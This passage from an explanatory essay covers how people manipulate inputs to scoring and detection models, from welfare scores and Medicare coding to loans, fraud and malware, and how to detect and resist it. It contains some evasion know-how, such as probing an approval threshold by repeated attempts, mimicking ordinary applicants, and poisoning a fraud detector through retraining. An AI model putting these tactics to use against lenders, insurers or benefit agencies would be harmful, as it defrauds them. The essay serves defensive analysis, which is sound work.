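In the country of Georgia, households themselves seem to have caused a similar jump. The welfare agency interviews poor families and gives each one a score. Payments fall in steps as the score rises, with the largest drop at 65,000. After a year, a household that thinks its score is wrong can ask for a new interview.

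In *Welfare Eligibility Manipulation*, McConnell and Millán-Quijano (2024) compared families' first and final scores. The distribution of first scores was smooth at cutoffs of 57,000, 60,000 and 65,000. The distribution of final scores was still smooth at the two lower cutoffs, but scores bunched just below 65,000. About 10% of households just below 65,000 had asked for a new interview, compared with about 30% just above it. Interviews the agency arranged for its own reasons showed no such difference.

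Honest appeals could also produce a jump. Suppose 1,000 households score just below the cutoff and 1,000 just above. If 10% of the lower group and 30% of the upper group get new interviews, and their new scores scatter widely, about 900 households remain just below and 700 just above. The density test would detect this gap even though nobody lied. A lender that lets refused applicants submit extra documents could see the same pattern.

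The raw inputs give better evidence of manipulation. Households that asked for another interview became much less likely to report rural assets, above all livestock, than households that the agency had called back. Reports of land and buildings, which are harder to hide or sell quickly, showed no such change. But the data do not show whether families hid their animals or sold them, and a family that has really lost its animals has a good reason to ask for a new score.

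McConnell and Millán-Quijano estimate that manipulation cost 25% of the initial welfare spending on the households they studied, and describe this as a conservative lower bound. But they measure attempted manipulation by requests for a new interview, so the figure may include some honest corrections.

### Comparing two whole distributions

A density test needs a known threshold. The population stability index (PSI), a common measure in credit scoring, compares an entire distribution with one from a reference period:

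PSI = Σ (*a*ᵢ − *e*ᵢ) × ln(*a*ᵢ / *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is the share of people in bin *i* during the reference period, and *a*ᵢ is the share now. If the two distributions are identical, the index is 0. Lenders often treat values below 0.1 as stable and values above 0.25 as a large change, but these limits are only conventions.

For the ten score bins around the lender's threshold, the expected share is 10% each. The actual shares are 6% in the lower five bins and 14% in the upper five, which gives

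PSI = 5 × (−0.04) × ln(0.6) + 5 × 0.04 × ln(1.4) = 0.17

However, a lender usually calculates the index over all applicants. Suppose the 1,000 people in these bins are part of a group of 10,000, and the other 9,000 scores have not changed. If the lender uses one bin for scores from 0.75 to 0.80 and another for 0.80 to 0.85, the index falls to 0.017, which looks stable. If a single bin covers 0.75 to 0.85, the index is 0, because all 200 people moved within that bin.

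New values also cause problems for the index. If nobody in the reference period was a florist, *e*ᵢ is zero for that occupation and the formula divides by zero. Lenders can avoid this by adding a small constant or merging rare categories, but merging may hide a sudden rise in invented occupations.

Small samples cause the opposite problem, because random variation raises the index even when nothing has changed. Its average is then about (*B* − 1)(1/*n* + 1/*m*), where *B* is the number of bins and *n* and *m* are the numbers of people in the two periods. With ten bins, this is 0.18 for 100 people in each period and 0.002 for 10,000. A fixed limit of 0.1 would produce frequent false alarms in small groups and miss real changes in large ones.

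### Extreme percentiles and segments

Averages can hide an attack by a small group. Suppose a lender uses a feature that runs from 0 to 1, and 1% of applicants raise theirs from 0.5 to 0.95. The mean rises by 0.01 × 0.45, or 0.0045. If the feature has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the lender gets 10,000 applications a month, the difference between two monthly means has a standard error of about 0.003, so the rise could easily be mistaken for normal sampling variation.

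The 99th percentile, the value that only 1% of applicants exceed, can move much further. Suppose it was 0.80 before the attack, and one applicant in a thousand had a value above 0.95. If the attack puts another 1% of applicants at 0.95, the 99th percentile jumps to 0.95. Almeida therefore advises monitoring the 1st, 10th, 90th and 99th percentiles as well as the mean. In his example chart, the 90th and 99th percentiles shift abruptly in one month while the mean barely changes.

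Splitting applicants into segments also makes small attacks easier to see. If the manipulators in this example all apply through a web browser, and browser users are 5% of applicants, then one in five browser users is a manipulator. The mean for that segment rises by 0.09, 20 times as much as the overall mean. In a similar example from Almeida, the average age rises suddenly among browser users, but the overall average hides the change because most people are on phones.

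### Monitoring each stage separately

A change that is obvious at one stage of the pipeline can be invisible at the next. Almeida recommends monitoring raw inputs, features, predictions and decisions separately. The table shows how this would work for the app lender.

| Stage | What the lender might see | How another stage could hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs | Many accounts with monthly deposits of 50,000 | Clipping turns every such month into 2,000 |
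| Features | Many occupations encoded as all zeros | The average score barely changes |
| Scores | Bunching just above 0.80 | The approval rate does not show where the extra approvals came from |
| Decisions | A sudden rise in approvals | The average score barely changes |

A small gain in score is enough to get applicants near the threshold approved, so approvals can rise while the average score stays almost the same. If 200 of a lender's 10,000 applicants each gained 0.05 and crossed the threshold, the lender would approve 200 more loans, but the average score would rise by only 0.001. Almeida shows the same pattern for a fictitious car insurer, whose rate of accepted claims peaks in one month while its average prediction looks normal.

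Almeida advises basing automatic alerts on decisions instead of features or scores to limit false alarms. For example, a bank might raise an alert if the rate of refused card purchases over six hours is more than 20% below the rate a week earlier. Comparing with the previous week accounts for regular daily and weekly patterns.

The advice makes sense for urgent alerts, but the decision rate alone would be a poor way to identify the cause. In Colombia, comparing the recorded scores with the underlying answers showed that most of the false data had entered before the scores were calculated. A lender that stored only its decisions could not make that comparison.

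### Televisions in Indonesia

People who don't know the threshold can't aim for it, so their manipulation may not create a jump. Indonesia uses a door-to-door census of housing and possessions to select families for social benefits, but keeps the formula secret. For *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests* (2020), Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues worked with the government to vary the questions in the 2015 census, which covered 25 million households. Census takers asked about flat-screen televisions in a randomly chosen half of the provinces and about the number of rooms in the other half.

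About six months later, a separate national survey of some 300,000 households asked about televisions in every province. Households in the provinces that had earlier received the television question were 15% less likely to report owning a flat-screen television. (The 16% that Björkegren and colleagues cite comes from an earlier version of the study.) Retailers' sales data showed no comparable fall, and Banerjee and colleagues conclude that false reporting accounts for at least 96% of the difference. By the next year's survey, the difference had disappeared.

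Without the randomly chosen provinces, the false reports would have been hard to detect. Only about 11% of households owned a flat-screen television, so a 15% fall was less than two percentage points. Ownership was probably rising quickly, since retailers in the data sold about 7.4 million sets between January 2013 and March 2016, almost as many as the estimated 7.8 million households that owned one. An analyst who compared one year's answers with the previous year's might have seen only growth.

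The result also shows that manipulation can spread to other data. The government did not use the follow-up survey to select beneficiaries, and its formula did not use the television question. Households apparently reacted to the possibility that their answers would count. However, similar tests with questions about rooms, toilets and phone SIM cards found no effect on reported ownership, so adding a question to a form does not always distort the answers.

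### Diagnosis codes in US health insurance

When a payment rises steadily with a score, manipulators have no single threshold to aim for, so the whole distribution may shift. Medicare Advantage payments work this way. These private plans are an option within Medicare, the US public health insurance programme that mainly covers older people. A formula turns each patient's recorded diagnoses into a risk score, which is higher for more serious diagnoses, and the government pays the insurer in proportion to that score.

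*Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026), from the health-policy organisation KFF, gives the example of a 73-year-old man with diabetes and heart failure. If the insurer reviews his medical records and adds a diagnosis of morbid obesity, the yearly payment it receives for him rises 18%, from $10,943 to $12,911.

Traditional Medicare serves as a comparison group because diagnoses there do not affect most payments to doctors and hospitals. Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, found that people in private plans had risk scores 6% to 16% higher than the same people would have had in traditional Medicare. According to *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, scores in private plans were about 14% higher in 2024 and will be about 10% higher in 2026. The drop is partly due to the government's revision of the formula. By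 law, the government also reduces these scores by at least 5.9%. MedPAC projects that the remaining excess of about 4% will cost $22 billion in 2026.

Insurers differ widely around these averages. In 2024, 16% of private-plan members were in plans whose excess was smaller than the legal correction. At the other extreme, eight insurers had average scores more than 20% above the level in traditional Medicare. A uniform correction therefore takes too much from some insurers and far too little from others.

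Sorting the diagnoses by origin narrows the search further. Insurers report the diagnoses that doctors record at visits, but they can also review old medical charts and add diagnoses from them. KFF found that these reviews raised payments for one in six people in private plans by adding diagnoses that appeared on no record of a doctor's visit.

MedPAC lists both fraudulent data and more thorough documentation among the causes of higher scores, and notes that the available data often cannot separate them, so a higher score does not prove fraud. Some of the extra diagnoses may be correct but ones that doctors in traditional Medicare had no reason to write down. Even then, the government overpays, because it fitted the formula to the less complete records of traditional Medicare. A model trained on incomplete data can therefore give the wrong result when it receives complete and accurate data.

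The size of the excess is also uncertain. *The Game(ing) isn’t Over*, from the health-insurance research centre Georgetown CHIR, reports that MedPAC lowered its estimate for 2025 from 16.4% to 12.5% after newer data arrived. Staff at the government's Medicare agency calculated that the revised formula would have left an excess of only 1.5% to 2% in 2022 after the legal correction. KFF considers this compatible with MedPAC's estimate of 4% for 2026, because the difference in coding tends to grow each year.

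### Attacks that these checks can miss

Distributions also change for ordinary reasons, such as an advertising campaign that brings in younger customers or a recession that lowers deposits, and the PSI responds to these changes too. The strongest studies therefore compared the suspicious data with a group that faced similar conditions but had less reason to manipulate, such as respondents to Colombia's household surveys or patients in traditional Medicare. A lender could create a comparison by recording a new feature for several months before the model uses it. But people may react as soon as someone asks the question, as the Indonesian households did.

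Random variation can hide small attacks. With 500 people expected on each side of the lender's threshold, the difference between the two counts has a standard error of about 32. Each person who crosses the threshold changes the difference by two, so about 32 people must cross before it reaches two standard errors. An attack that moves 20 people a month across the threshold would probably go unnoticed in one month, but a year of combined data would reveal it, provided nothing else changed.

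Checking more segments and percentiles makes small attacks easier to find but also produces more false alarms. If a bank monitors four percentiles of 200 features in ten segments, it makes 8,000 comparisons a day. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, about 80 of them would raise an alarm even if nothing was wrong.

Some lenders use different thresholds for different cases, such as 0.80 for small loans and 0.85 for large ones. Testing all applications at 0.80 would make the jump among small loans harder to detect, because large loans have no threshold there. The lender can fix this by subtracting each applicant's threshold from their score and testing for a jump at zero. Camacho and Conover avoided the problem by excluding rural families, whose eligibility thresholds were different. Subtracting thresholds is less reliable if applicants can choose their threshold. Someone with a score of 0.82 may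 honestly ask for a smaller loan to qualify, which also produces an excess of applicants just above zero.

Adversaries can also imitate ordinary applicants, as in the mimicry attack on card payments. Among the lender's past applicants, 1,000 stated an income between 75,000 and 99,999, so a few dozen false incomes in that range would look normal. If the false incomes raise applicants' scores by different amounts, the scores will not bunch at the threshold either.

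Relationships between features are harder to imitate, especially when the data come from different sources. Our applicant's stated income of 60,000 is 1.4 times her monthly deposits of 42,000. If she states 75,000, the ratio rises to 1.8. The stated income and the deposits may each be common on their own, but a rise in the number of applicants with high ratios would suggest that people have started to overstate their incomes. It could also mean that more of them get paid in cash.

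Repayment data can help separate these explanations. If people who state at least 75,000 begin to default more often while default rates in the other bands stay the same, false statements become a more likely cause. But this evidence takes months to arrive, and by then the lender has already paid out the loans.

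## Tests of countermeasures and what they cost

Repayment data arrive too late to stop the losses, so lenders also try to prevent manipulation or make it cost more than a loan is worth. They can use different data, change how they compute features or train the model, or limit how people use the system.

Much of the measured evidence comes from malware detection. It applies only partly to lending, because a lender needs signs that an applicant will repay, whereas a malware detector can ignore signs that a file is harmless.

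### Dropping, checking or replacing a feature

Almeida calls dropping a vulnerable feature the simplest option, though not necessarily the best. Related features can take its place. If the lender drops stated income and retrains, the new model will probably give more weight to occupation, which applicants also declare themselves.

In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) compared a detector that uses EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features for Windows programs, with one that uses only 40 hand-picked features. These 40, which include the number of functions a program imports, are hard for an attacker to change without the program's source code. They then ran eight automated attacks on 200 malicious files that each model had detected.

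The table shows the AUC (the chance that a model ranks a random malicious file above a random harmless one) and the share of files that resisted all eight attacks.

| Model | AUC, EMBER | Resisted, EMBER | AUC, 40 features | Resisted, 40 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 96.2% | 81.0% | 94.6% | 98.5% |
| Boosted trees | 97.5% | 75.0% | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| Neural network | 91.6% | 82.0% | 89.9% | 100% |
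| Nearest neighbours | 88.6% | 0% | 83.7% | 93.5% |

Boosted trees lost accuracy, with the share of wrongly ranked pairs tripling from 2.5% to 7.7%. The random forest lost much less. Each attack had only 60 seconds per file. An attacker with the source code could change some of the 40 features.

Gimenez and colleagues also automated the selection. They examined 1,033 attacked files and dropped every feature that an attack had lowered. A random forest trained on the remaining features did slightly better than one trained on the hand-picked features. It had an AUC of 95.2% and resisted every attack. However, this method protects only against the kinds of change that appear in the attacked files.

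The lender could check stated income for a random share of applicants instead of dropping it. Suppose a false statement gains an applicant a loan worth 50 to her, but she loses access to later loans worth 200 if caught. If the lender checks a share *q* of applications, lying leaves her worse off on average when 200*q* exceeds 50(1 − *q*), so checking just over 20% is enough. A fraudster with a disposable identity might lose only 10 when caught, and the lender would then have to check more than 83%.

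Almeida also suggests replacing what users provide with older information from a trusted source. If the lender ignores the latest three months of deposits, a large deposit made just before applying has no effect, but an applicant who plans ahead can make the deposit more than three months early. The delay also hides genuine changes, so someone who lost her job two months ago still looks employed.

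### Do fewer features make a model easier to fool?

Researchers disagree about whether removing features helps. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016) found that networks with very few features were often easier to fool, with misclassification rates above 90% in some cases. According to the paper, this is because each remaining feature has more influence on the decision. But in some tests that kept the most important features, the smaller networks were harder to fool.

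*Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (2023) found that reducing the number of features to 500 made almost no difference to its attack's success rate. The attack succeeded 98.6% and 99.5% of the time against networks that used all the features from two datasets, and 100% of the time against networks that used 500. Because the attack rarely failed even against the full feature sets, the experiment had little room to show that removing features makes networks easier to attack, though it could have shown an improvement.

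Izmailov, McDaniel and colleagues (2018) reached a more favourable result in *Enablers Of Adversarial Attacks in Machine Learning*, using images of the handwritten digits 3 and 8. Removing pixels that barely varied, which left 298 of the original 784, made little difference. When they also removed pixels that carried little information about which digit the image showed, leaving 17, attacks caused far fewer errors. The strongest attack they describe on these 17 pixels still raised the error rate from 3.4% to 93% for 3s and from 6.0% to 55% for 8s.

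The studies limit the attacker in different ways, which explains much of the disagreement. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of features between 0 and 1. If the attacker can move every feature by up to *r*, the score can change by at most *r* times the sum of the absolute weights. If the attacker can instead switch *k* features between 0 and 1, the score can change by at most the sum of the *k* largest absolute weights.

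The next table applies both limits to three invented detectors. A change of 0.30 is enough to reverse a decision.

| Detector | Largest change if every feature may move by 0.2 | Largest change if three features may switch |
|---|---|---|
| 100 features, each with weight 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 10 features with weight 0.10 and 90 with weight 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| 10 features, each with weight 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

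If a designer drops the second detector's 90 weak features, the attack that moves every feature no longer works, but the attack that switches three features still does. Izmailov and colleagues limited the change to each pixel, so their result fits this case. If the designer instead concentrates the first detector's weight on ten features, the attack that switches three features begins to work. This matches the malware experiments, where features are yes-or-no values and attackers change a few of them.

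A 2025 competition for Android malware detectors also showed the value of spreading weight more evenly across features. *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) reports that DREBIN, an ordinary linear detector, caught 77.3% of unaltered malware but only 0.5% after an attack that could change 25 features. SecSVM, a linear detector with more even weights, caught 75.4% of unaltered malware and 15.0% after the attack.

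Neither limit measures how hard a change is for a real adversary to make. The 40 features that Gimenez and colleagues chose helped because they were hard to alter. Ordinary statistical selection isn't based on that difficulty. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017) identified features of malicious PDF files that persist when attackers disguise the file. A standard method that keeps the most predictive features included all of these only when it kept 510 features for one detector, and 154 and 83 for two others.

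*Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2020) also notes that feature selection can reduce security, and proposes a method that accounts for the changes an adversary could make. A lender that wants a smaller model should therefore first choose features by where they come from and what they cost to manipulate, then check how much accuracy the model loses.

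### Changes to the pipeline

Almeida recommends coarser bins for sensitive features that the lender can't drop. He expects them to reduce accuracy slightly and to block small changes that don't cross a bin edge, but gives no measurements. The competition results suggest that coarse features offer little protection by themselves. Every DREBIN feature is a yes-or-no value, the coarsest possible encoding, yet 25 changes hid nearly all the malware from the ordinary linear detector.

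An applicant can also evade a range check by giving a false value within the valid range, or shift a median by raising her deposits over several months.

Replacing an input with a neutral value can remove a known weak point, but it can also lower honest applicants' scores. In the earlier audit, stating an income of at least 75,000 raised the average score by about 0.07, and 1,200 of 10,000 past applicants had stated that much. If the lender replaces all such incomes with a neutral value, nobody gains by inventing one. But suppose 300 of these 1,200 applicants had stated their incomes honestly and scored from 0.80 to just under 0.87. Losing 0.07 would put all 300 below the threshold.

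For this reason, neutral values may work better as an emergency measure. Almeida advises building a switch that lets staff replace vulnerable values during an attack without releasing new software. It could also tighten the decision threshold, stop automatic approvals, or turn on a simpler model that doesn't use the vulnerable features.

### Monotonic classifiers

With a monotonic classifier, adding content never lowers the suspicion score. Suppose a fraud detector scores each payment's suspicion from 0 to 1 and averages the scores over an account. A thief makes one payment scoring 0.9, then hides it among nine ordinary payments scoring 0.1 each. The average falls from 0.9 to 0.18. If the detector uses the maximum instead, the account's score stays at 0.9 however many ordinary payments the thief adds.

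The protection also makes false alarms more likely for honest customers who make many payments. If an ordinary payment has a 1% chance of looking suspicious, a customer with ten payments has a 10% chance of at least one false alarm, and a customer with 100 payments has a 63% chance. With an average, the customer's other payments would help offset the suspicious one.

*Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to more than a million programs. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, its classifier detected 62% of later malware, about 13% less than an ordinary classifier that could use any feature. Microsoft notes that attackers can still evade such models by removing malicious features.

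Newer results show that the loss in detection performance depends heavily on the design. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) trained ordinary and monotonic Android malware detectors on apps from 2021 and tested them on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. They compared the detectors using F1, a score out of 100 that is high only when a detector catches most malware and raises few false alarms. In the attack shown in the table, the attacker had full knowledge of the detector and could add up to 100 pieces of harmless code to each malicious app.

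| Type of detector | F1, ordinary | F1, monotonic | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30.5 | 23.6 | 100% | 0% |
| Boosted trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 100% | 0% |
| Neural network on fixed features | 37.5 | 13.1 | 100% | 0% |
| MalSets and its ordinary version | 48.1 | 38.4 | 96.5% | 0% |

The new design, MalSets, turns every feature of an app into a list of numbers with a text-encoding model, takes the maximum at each position across the lists, and combines these maxima with non-negative weights. It can use more evidence than detectors with a fixed list of features because it can encode features that never appeared in the training data. Making it monotonic lowered its F1 by 20%, but it still scored higher than ten of the twelve existing detectors in the comparison.

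Imposing the constraint on only part of a model can reduce its performance without stopping the attack. When Herzog and colleagues required non-negative weights only in the last layer of the older neural network, its F1 fell from 37.5 to 17.5 and the attack still succeeded every time. Earlier layers could still turn added harmless code into lower inputs to the last layer.

The feature pipeline can break the guarantee in the same way. On the EMBER features, monotonic boosted trees resisted only 73.5% of the attacks in Gimenez and colleagues' experiment, slightly fewer than ordinary boosted trees did. Some EMBER features are shares, such as the proportion of a file's text made up of a particular byte, and adding other text lowers them. Adding a payment to an account can also lower means, shares and standard deviations computed over its payments, but not counts or maxima.

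Gimenez and colleagues prove that any detector that resists all the changes an attacker can make is equivalent to a monotonic classifier on suitably computed features. For example, if an attacker replaces one Windows function call with another that does the same job, the count of the first function falls but the combined count stays the same. Their ERDALT method learns such combinations from examples of attacks. It raised the neural network's resistance from 82% to 96% and its AUC from 91.6% to 93.0%. A monotonic network without the learned combinations did worse than the ordinary network on both measures.

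For a lender, a full monotonic constraint would mean that extra deposits could never improve an applicant's score. A lender can still apply the principle to signs of risk, for example by using the number of loans repaid late instead of the share. A borrower whose only loan was repaid late can halve the share by taking out a small loan and repaying it on time, but the number stays at one. Using the number disadvantages borrowers with long records, who have had more chances to be late.

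### Trees that account for manipulation costs

Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues tested XGBoost, an ordinary boosted-tree model, on the Android competition's benchmark for comparison, although nobody had entered it. It caught 73.4% of unaltered malware but only 0.2% after 25 changes to the features. One remedy is to choose each split in a tree by how well it would work after people respond to it, using a separate estimate of how far they could move each feature.

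Suppose the lender has records of 500 borrowers who repaid and 500 who defaulted. A split on stated income classifies 400 of each group correctly, and a split on deposits classifies 380 of each. We assume only future defaulters manipulate their data. The table shows accuracy if everyone who could cross a threshold did so.

| Split | No manipulation | Same limit for both features | Limit based on cost |
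|---|---|---|---|
| Stated income | 80% | 76% | 40% |
| Deposits | 76% | 70% | 70% |

Under the cost-based limit, all 400 refused defaulters can cross the income threshold, because anyone can type a higher income, but only 60 can find enough money to cross the deposit threshold. The uniform limit instead lets each feature move by the same fraction of its range. Under that limit, 40 defaulters can cross the income threshold and 60 can cross the deposit threshold, which wrongly makes stated income look like the safer choice.

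If nobody manipulates, using deposits instead of stated income lowers the lender's accuracy by four percentage points. If a share *s* of the people who could cross actually do, accuracy in percent is 80 − 40*s* with stated income and 76 − 6*s* with deposits. Deposits are the better choice when *s* exceeds about 12%.

In a full model, the training algorithm has to apply the cost estimates at every split, or a later split on stated income could reopen the same weakness. The estimates also need updating when manipulation becomes easier, for example when a company starts selling false payslips.

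*Adversarial robustness with nonuniform perturbations* applies a related idea to adversarial training, allowing larger changes to some features than to others. In tests on malware, credit risk and spam, its models resisted realistic attacks better than models trained with a uniform limit. The method sets the limits using feature importance and the correlations between features. These statistics are easy to calculate, but they don't measure how hard a feature is to fake, such as whether a loan applicant can simply type in a false value, as with income, or needs money to create one, as with deposit history.

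### Adversarial training

Adversarial training hardens a model by training it on attacked examples. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues adapted it to yes-or-no features. For each batch of apps, their program finds the features that would most increase the model's error if changed, alters a limited number of them, and trains the model on the result. It reuses each batch several times, so the alterations change as the model learns.

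The table gives their results for Android malware. The attacker could query the detector without limit and see its confidence scores.

| Detector | False alarms | Caught, no attack | Caught, 25 changes | Caught, 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.4% | 75.4% | 15.3% | 5.2% |
| Trained with up to 75 changes | 1.1% | 81.4% | 31.4% | 10.0% |
| Trained with up to 100 changes | 1.6% | 84.2% | 37.7% | 9.6% |
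| DeepTrust | 1.0% | 78.3% | 43.3% | 19.9% |

The stronger adversarial training raised false alarms among the 5,000 harmless test apps from 19 to 78, although Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues conclude that adversarial training does not harm performance on unaltered apps. Some of the apparent robustness may come from flagging more apps overall, and a fairer comparison would set every model to the same false-alarm rate.

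DeepTrust won the competition's track for attacks on feature vectors while keeping false alarms below the 1% limit. It checks each app with two adversarially trained networks in sequence and uses their confidence to choose which one makes the final decision, so an attacker who fools one may still have to fool the other. DeepTrust still missed four-fifths of the malware after 100 changes, but it caught 77.7% of the altered malware when an attacker who didn't know the model modified real apps.

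Evidence from credit data is less encouraging. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* reports that adversarial training raised a small neural network's AUC under attack from about 0.658 to 0.666. But the AUC without an attack rose by about the same amount, from 0.735 to 0.743, so the attack still reduced it by about 0.077. Calibration, the match between predicted and actual default rates, improved more clearly. The calibration error under attack fell from 0.081 to about 0.03, which would help a lender set interest rates and reserves even if applicants could still improve their ranking.

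Almeida suggests the simpler method of adding random noise to vulnerable features during training. In the credit experiment, noise gave some protection but consistently less than adversarial training, because random changes rarely shift features in the direction an attacker would choose.

### Secrecy and limits on repeated attempts

Hiding the model makes attacks succeed less often, but many still work. In Herzog and colleagues' tests, an attacker with full knowledge evaded the non-monotonic detectors 96% of the time on average. An attacker who knew nothing about the features and added random pieces of harmless code still succeeded 62% of the time. This second attacker could make up to 100 additions and learned after each one whether the detector still flagged the app.

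*Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023) simulated thefts from the accounts of 30 bank customers. A thief with full knowledge of the fraud detector stole up to €1 million unnoticed. When the thief had partial or no knowledge, the detector caught the attack between 55% and 91% of the time, but the thief still stole between €42,000 and €388,000 on average.

Almeida advises slowing trial and error, for example by letting customers request an insurance policy only once a month. Suppose an applicant wants to find the lowest stated income that gets her approved, and knows it is between 50,000 and 100,000. If she tries the middle of the remaining range each time, six attempts leave a range less than 1,000 wide. This takes minutes with instant answers but half a year at one attempt a month.

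An organised group with 30 similar accounts can get round the limit by testing 30 evenly spaced incomes at once, which narrows the range to about 1,600 in the first month. The lender therefore has to limit attempts per person, which depends on recognising accounts that belong together. The limit also means that honest applicants who make a mistake on the form have to wait a month to correct it.

Almeida also suggests delaying the answer by a few hours, which makes it harder for casual users to connect what they did with the result. The delay does little against a group that records every application and compares the results later.

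### Retraining and its risks

Almeida argues that frequent retraining is the only sustainable defence for large systems. Writing a rule against every new trick makes a system hard to maintain, and attackers soon find another trick. If the lender accepts that some attacks will succeed, it can use them as training examples for the next model.

Herzog and colleagues tested this idea with malware. Each month, an analyst correctly labelled the 400 apps the detector was least certain about, and the detector learned from them. The first two columns of figures show how often the full-knowledge attack succeeded, first when the attacked apps never entered this process and then when they did.

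| Detector | Attack success, no attacked apps in training | Attack success, attacked apps in training | F1 without attack | F1 with attacked apps in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN (linear) | 100% | 100% | 30.5 | 0.0 |
| Boosted trees | 100% | 81% | 38.1 | 9.1 |
| Neural network on fixed features | 100% | 55% | 37.5 | 17.4 |
| DRMD (reinforcement learning) | 100% | 26% | 43.6 | 32.3 |
| MalSets, ordinary version | 96.5% | 24.5% | 48.1 | 36.7 |
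| MalSets, monotonic | 0% | 0% | 38.4 | 38.4 |

Retraining greatly improved some detectors but did not help the linear one. In another test, the attacker kept altering each app until the detector's confidence was high enough to keep the app out of the analyst's sample. The attack's success rate fell to 21% against DRMD. It stayed at 24.5% against the ordinary version of MalSets, but that detector's F1 dropped further, from 36.7 to 30.3.

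The result depends on the analyst recognising the attacked apps as malware, and fraud detectors often lack such reliable labels. Paladini and colleagues describe a thief who sends transfers that the detector classifies as legitimate. The bank then adds them to the training data with that label, which makes the next model less likely to flag similar transfers. For example, if the detector flags transfers above 500 from an account, the thief might send 450. After retraining, the limit might rise to 600, and the thief could then send 550. Frequent retraining would speed this up.

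These transfers are hard to filter out because they imitate the victim's normal behaviour. Paladini and colleagues found no significant improvement from either a defence that spots unusual records or standard adversarial training.

One defence, tested by the researchers who proposed it, creates artificial frauds by altering the parts of real, legitimate transactions that a thief could control. It labels the ones the detector misses as fraud and adds them to the training data. Against thieves with limited knowledge, the defence sometimes stopped the theft completely, and otherwise reduced the average amount stolen by 32–96%. When the thief knew about the defence, the reduction was 18–84%. A detector based on active learning was an exception, with smaller improvements and some worse results.

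The countermeasure increased false alarms by 13% to 83%, depending on the model. A bank that now investigates 1,000 false alarms a week would have to investigate between 1,130 and 1,830. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) cites a similar problem in earlier work, where retraining on attacked files drastically increased false alarms.

A bank could also wait until customers have had time to report fraud before it trains on their transfers. But the simulated attacks lasted up to about two months, and waiting that long would leave the model about two months behind new kinds of fraud. The app lender has a similar choice but would have to wait longer. Repayment is a more reliable label, but the lender doesn't get it until the loan falls due, and it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

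### Why organisations seldom use these defences

Mink, Kaur and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers about attacks on machine-learning models for *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy* (2023). Nearly half had not heard of such attacks, and only one had put a defence in place.

Part of the problem was that participants learned what their projects, employers and courses required, which rarely included attacks on models. Some also misunderstood the risk. One, whose company let clients send data to its models over the internet, believed an attacker would need access to the company's internal systems to mislead the models.

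The division of work made it harder to notice weaknesses in feature pipelines. Several data scientists didn't know how colleagues had collected or processed their data, and one data engineer didn't know how the modelling team would use it. Someone needs both kinds of knowledge to work out which features an adversary can change. Security staff often worked separately from both groups, and in most cases nobody was clearly responsible for protecting the model.

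Participants who wanted to add a defence also lacked time, money and ready-made software. Some said their clients would accept lower accuracy if the threat were serious enough, while another thought a bank would refuse any loss of accuracy. That objection is reasonable given the accuracy losses measured in the experiments, especially when the organisation has no evidence that anyone is attacking its model.

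The interviews can't show how common these problems are, because Mink and colleagues recruited participants through a freelancing website and did not aim for a representative sample. Several participants worked on tasks such as sales forecasting or transcribing calls, where few people would gain from manipulating the data, so having no defence may have been sensible. But some built models for banks or defence agencies, and none of the 21 participants reported monitoring a model for attacks. A team that doesn't monitor for attacks can measure how much a defence reduces accuracy but has no way to estimate the losses it would prevent.
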